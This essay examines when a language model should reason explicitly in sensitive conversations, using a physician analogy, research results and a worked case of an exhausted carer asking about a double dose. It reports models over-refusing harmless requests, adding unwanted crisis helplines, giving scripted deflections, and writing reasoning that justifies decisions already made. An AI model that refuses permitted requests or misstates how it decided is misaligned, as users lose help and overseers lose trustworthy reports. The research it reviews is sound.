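Ambiguous cases are likely to matter more as developers rely less on detailed rules. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the self-harm section of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to cover delusions and mania, and included examples of good replies. A year later, it reorganised the document around five values, including care and harm minimisation. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that more capable models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The document still sets firm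 limits, and normally treats a user's instructions as the best guide to what the user wants.

Deliberative alignment began as a way to make models recall the right rule and apply it. When no rule determines the answer, a model has to weigh values against each other, and results on rule-following are weak evidence of how well it will do so. OpenAI is now exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind its principles, which might help them in situations the policy's writers did not foresee.

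## When a model should reason explicitly in a sensitive conversation

The medical experiments suggest that a language model should reason explicitly over written policy when a sensitive conversation is hard to interpret, and answer directly when it isn't. This inference from the research on physicians depends on several premises, and no published study appears to have made it.

### The argument from physicians to models

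1. Physicians' quick diagnoses are usually right in routine cases and often wrong in complex ones.
2. Reflection corrects some of the errors in complex cases and changes little in routine ones, provided the physician has the relevant knowledge.
3. A model's quick replies to sensitive messages are also usually good when the person's situation is clear, and worse when the message is ambiguous or misleading.
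4. Explicit reasoning over policy corrects a model's errors in much the same way as reflection corrects a physician's.
5. Reasoning has costs, such as delay, so a model shouldn't do it where it gains nothing.
6. Therefore, a model should reason explicitly over policy when a sensitive conversation is ambiguous or misleading, and otherwise reply directly.

The first premise follows from how researchers define routine and complex cases, and the second rests mainly on Mamede and Schmidt's own experiments. The third is plausible, but hardly anyone has measured it. The fourth is the most doubtful, because it assumes that a finding about people also applies to models.

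In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models with and without a chain of thought on six tasks where thinking in words makes people do worse. In three of the tasks, the chain of thought made the models do worse too. In one of these, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden pattern and judged whether a new string fitted it. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered at once and 64.4% when it reasoned first. In the other three tasks, reasoning had mixed effects and sometimes helped.

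Liu and colleagues had expected roughly this split because they considered why thinking hurts people in each task. Faces are hard to describe in words, for both people and models. People also choose badly when they deliberate over a long list of features, but this is probably because they can't keep all the features in mind, a limit models don't have.

The benefit physicians get from reflection will carry over to models only if its cause does. Physicians may benefit because they reread findings they had passed over. A model has access to the whole conversation as it writes, so it may gain less from rereading. Physicians may instead benefit because they think of another disease, in which case a model might benefit from considering another interpretation of a message. Researchers haven't established which of these explanations is right.

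### Where the comparison is weak

Researchers can't measure the benefit of reasoning as precisely in sensitive conversations as in diagnosis, because a reply to a distressed person can be good in many ways. The clinicians who assessed ChatGPT for OpenAI disagreed on about a quarter of judgements. Researchers can still count clear failures, such as a missed suicide threat.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* that the lack of a single right answer also makes it harder to train a model to reason. A maths problem usually has one answer, which the model has to work out, but a harmful request has many safe replies, including a refusal that takes no thought. When they trained a model on harmful requests alone, its responses became much shorter and it began refusing harmless requests as well.

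Another difference is that physicians who reflect have to rely on what they remember, while a model given a written policy can use content that someone else has worked out. To produce example reasoning, Pathmanathan and Huang gave a model the safety policies, told it to cite the relevant passages, and asked it to treat them as its memory. This is more like giving a physician a checklist of diseases than asking the physician to reflect.

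In the Berlin experiment with simulated patients, a list of diseases helped students only if the right disease was on it. A policy may similarly help in situations its writers foresaw but mislead in others. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem of this kind in three Qwen models. With detailed safety rules in their prompts, the models refused harmless requests after matching them to prohibited categories that didn't apply.

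The right instructions can also help a model without telling it to reason for longer. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models give emotional support. GPT-5 was much worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back advice when people wanted someone to listen. When the researchers told it to reflect and validate feelings, and to give advice only if asked, its score for restraint rose by 3.46 points to 9.32 on a ten-point scale. The gain was just under half as large with two other judge models. So if a model does better with a policy in view, the improvement may come mostly from what the policy says rather than from the reasoning.

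A model may also write out reasons for a decision it has already made. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls such a decision a pre-committed answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal state whether it would use a software tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that state to favour the opposite choice, the model switched in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. Its written reasoning often justified the new choice. Ri and colleagues found a similar pattern in refusals.

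However, this seems to depend on how difficult the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easier questions, which mainly tested recall, the researchers could identify the final answer from the model's internal state well before the written reasoning revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged gradually in both the internal state and the written reasoning, especially with DeepSeek-R1.

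This is the closest parallel in models to the difference between routine and complex cases, and it gives the fourth premise some support. But the science questions had right answers, and a model that needs to work through a chemistry problem may not need to work through a conversation about grief. Like the models, physicians who reflect usually keep their first diagnosis.

The comparison is also misleading if we assume that every sensitive conversation is complex. A conversation is sensitive if a poor reply could do harm, and complex if a quick reply is likely to be poor. Someone who says plainly that they intend to kill themselves tonight is in great danger, but a well-trained model should be able to respond well without long deliberation, by taking the statement seriously, asking about their immediate safety and urging them to get emergency help.

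Other messages look ordinary but are hard to answer well. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), 54.8% of models' harmful replies came in the early stages of a crisis, when people showed their distress indirectly. That figure would be less striking if most of all the replies, harmful or not, came from those stages. Still, a model that reasoned only when it saw alarming words would probably miss many of the conversations where it most needed to.

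### An exhausted carer's question

Suppose a woman writes to a model late in the evening. She says she has looked after her father alone for two years and can't remember when she last slept through the night. She says he has finally gone quiet, and asks whether it matters if he gets his evening tablets twice.

The most striking detail is her exhaustion, which suggests that she is worried about making a mistake. A model could test this first reading in the same way as a physician tests a first diagnosis:

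| Reading | Signs for | Signs against | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is afraid of making a mistake (first reading) | She is tired enough to lose track; she asks about consequences | She asks about the evening tablets, late in the evening | A question about how to keep track of doses |
| He has already had a double dose | The timing; he has "finally gone quiet" | She doesn't say that it has happened | The name of the medicine; when he took it; a plea for urgent help |
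| She wants to make him sleep | Her exhaustion; her relief that he is quiet | He is already quiet | A complaint about his nights; a question about how to settle him |
| She is thinking of harming him or herself | Her exhaustion and isolation; a question about extra medicine | She asks whether it matters, as if she hopes it doesn't | Hopelessness; a wish for it all to end |

The second reading is the most urgent, though it may not be the most likely. If the father has had too much of a sedating medicine, his quietness could be a symptom. A reader who focuses on the daughter's exhaustion could easily miss this, much as a physician who notices a cholesterol drug may miss an overactive thyroid.

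Unlike a physician with a vignette, the model doesn't have to settle on one reading. Saparina and Lapata (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that models often commit to one interpretation without saying so. They trained models to list the possible interpretations and answer each one. That works for a factual question, but it would be cruel to show a tired woman a list of interpretations that included harming her father.

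A model could ask her what she means instead. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes a sample rule that a model should ask a short clarifying question before answering if missing context could change which safety policy applies. Following this rule literally could be dangerous here, because her father may need help before she replies. The model would do better to ask whether he has had extra tablets tonight and, in the same message, tell her to call emergency services if he is hard to wake or his breathing seems wrong. If he has had extra but seems well, she should still call a poison helpline or a doctor now. The model could then ask how she is coping.

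A poor reply might recognise the distress but offer only a script, which would not help the father. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini often told people in crisis that it was sorry they felt this way but couldn't give the help they needed, then suggested a mental health professional.

If the woman had written last week that she couldn't go on, the fourth reading would become much more likely. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it had trained ChatGPT to make better use of context from earlier messages, and that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%.

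Suppose the same woman writes again a few months later. Her father has died, and she wants help wording a thank-you card to the nurses who looked after him. The conversation is sensitive because she is grieving, but her request has only one sensible reading, so the table would have a single row. She needs only a kind sentence and a good draft of the card. If the model searched for hidden danger, it might add a crisis helpline she didn't want. This is a real risk, since *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found that newer GPT models are better than older ones at recognising crises but worse at staying quiet when they should.

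The carer's question is an example of how reasoning could help, but a model may not need to write out the table, because a well-trained one might ask about tonight's tablets straight away.

### Three policies for a developer

One policy is to have the model reason in every sensitive conversation. Its main advantage is that nobody has to identify the hard ones in advance. Physicians often feel sure of a wrong diagnosis, and a model that took the carer's question at face value would similarly have no reason to stop and think. A needless delay of a few seconds is also far less harmful than a missed overdose, which can be fatal. OpenAI briefly applied this policy to conversations that showed signs of acute distress, routing them to a reasoning model.

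These conversations are also a tiny share of the total. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts, 0.03% signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% signs of psychosis or mania. Even if these categories don't overlap, they make up fewer than one message in 1,000, so reasoning explicitly about all of them would add little to the cost of running the service.

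But the developer still has to find these messages, which OpenAI compares to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a detector catches 90% of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and wrongly flags 1% of all others. In a million messages, it would catch 450 of the 500 with such signs and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 95% of the flagged messages would be false alarms. The developer could still have the model reason about the roughly 1% of messages that are flagged. The greater danger is that a model looking for a crisis will treat ordinary people as if they were in one.

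A second policy is to reason only when the conversation is ambiguous or misleading. This makes most sense if reasoning can make easy replies worse, and some evidence suggests it does. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extra thinking helped models with questions about what people meant in a social situation, where the literal reading was wrong, but it made answers worse on some other kinds of question, where the model's first intuition was sometimes right.

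Choosing well when to reason explicitly could make a model much more accurate. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Qwen3-32B answered questions about what people believe about one another's beliefs. At the hardest level, it got 58 questions right both with and without reasoning, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without. Reasoning every time would give 107 correct answers, while choosing the right mode every time would give 146. But the questions it got right only without reasoning were as complex as those it got right only with reasoning, so a model can't decide when to reason from complexity alone.

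Two teams have trained models to make this choice. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture of harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests. It learned to reason longer on the ambiguous ones, and it combined safety with helpfulness better than similar models that didn't reason. But the ambiguous requests all sounded harmful and weren't, so the team tested only one kind of ambiguity.

Wang and colleagues gave models a tool for looking up safety rules and trained them to decide when to use it. During training, the models tended to consult the rules too often, so the researchers gave extra weight to whichever choice was rarer. The table shows average results for Qwen3-8B on tests of safety and of over-refusal:

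| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| With the tool, before training | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| After STAR-1 training, without the tool | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| After training to choose when to use the tool | 99.0% | 4.3% |

This is the best evidence for selective reasoning, because the final model improved on both measures. The results may overstate the improvement somewhat, because Wang and colleagues used the same family of safety classifier to reward the model in training and to judge it afterwards. They also drew some training requests from the same collection as one of the over-refusal tests. On the other four tests, the trained model refused an average of 4.1% of harmless requests, up from 2.6% for the original. That 1.5-point rise is still worth accepting for a 30-point gain in safety.

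A third policy is to rely mainly on trained judgement and use explicit reasoning sparingly, on the grounds that it seldom changes the outcome. Huang and colleagues tested 11 models on emotional support with reasoning switched on and off. The average change was 0.17 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.57. Three models improved significantly and none got significantly worse. Training made a larger difference. For example, GPT-5.4 regained 1.71 of the points that GPT-5 had lost on restraint.

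OpenAI's updated Model Spec also puts more weight on judgement. A model with good judgement would reply well to the carer without delay, and would respond sensibly in conversations that no detector had flagged.

Huang and colleagues averaged their results over all conversations, which could hide a benefit from explicit reasoning in hard ones. Their scores also came from other models, and human ratings of such conversations agree only moderately (a correlation of about 0.45). Training doesn't always improve judgement either, as GPT-5's loss of restraint shows. Developers who rely on training need to test each new model for such losses.

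### A decision rule with invented numbers

The choice between these policies depends on a few quantities. Suppose we score each reply from 0 to 1, and let:

- *d* be the share of sensitive conversations that are hard (0.05)
- *g* be the average gain from reasoning in a hard conversation (0.10)
- *h* be the average loss from reasoning in an easy one (0.01)
- *c* be the cost of the delay, on the same scale (0.002)

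These values are invented. Compared with never reasoning, the average benefit of always reasoning is

*dg* − (1 − *d*)*h* − *c* = 0.005 − 0.0095 − 0.002 = −0.0065.

Reasoning improves replies in a hard conversation ten times as much as it worsens them in an easy one. But easy conversations are 19 times as common, so always reasoning makes replies worse on average.

Now suppose a trigger starts the reasoning in 80% of hard conversations and 10% of easy ones. The model then reasons in 0.04 + 0.095 = 13.5% of conversations, and the average benefit is

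0.8 × 0.005 − 0.1 × 0.0095 − 0.135 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0028.

The next table adds a weaker trigger, which catches only 50% of hard conversations, and shows what happens if reasoning does no harm in easy ones:

| | Always reason | Trigger catches 80% | Trigger catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some harm in easy conversations (*h* = 0.01) | −0.0065 | 0.0028 | 0.0013 |
| No harm in easy conversations (*h* = 0) | 0.0030 | 0.0037 | 0.0023 |

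If reasoning doesn't harm easy replies, reasoning every time is better than using the weak trigger but worse than using the strong one. A trigger has to catch about 65% of hard conversations to be better than reasoning every time. If reasoning does harm easy replies, even the weak trigger is better.

Reasoning more often makes more sense when the stakes are high. If an improvement in a hard conversation matters ten times as much as in the figures above, because it might save a life, always reasoning scores 0.0385 and the 80% trigger scores 0.0388, which is practically a tie. If it matters 20 times as much, always reasoning scores higher, at 0.0885 compared with 0.0788, because missing the improvement in the hard conversations that the trigger doesn't catch matters so much more.

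But if reasoning brings no gain in hard conversations (*g* = 0), the best policy is never to reason, however high the stakes. This is a serious possibility, because the average change with more reasoning in the crisis benchmark K-Bench was −0.0058 on the scale used here, before accounting for any harm from delay. That average could reflect a gain in hard conversations outweighed by small losses in easy ones, or no gain anywhere.

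A developer could also reduce the delay by having the model start reasoning in every sensitive conversation and stop once its answer has settled. Boppana and colleagues did this with their multiple-choice questions, using the model's internal state to decide when to stop. This cut up to 80% of the reasoning text on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. But their method detects when a model has reached its own final answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the model settled early on the interpretation that the carer was only worried about a future mistake, it would stop reasoning and might never ask about tonight's tablets.
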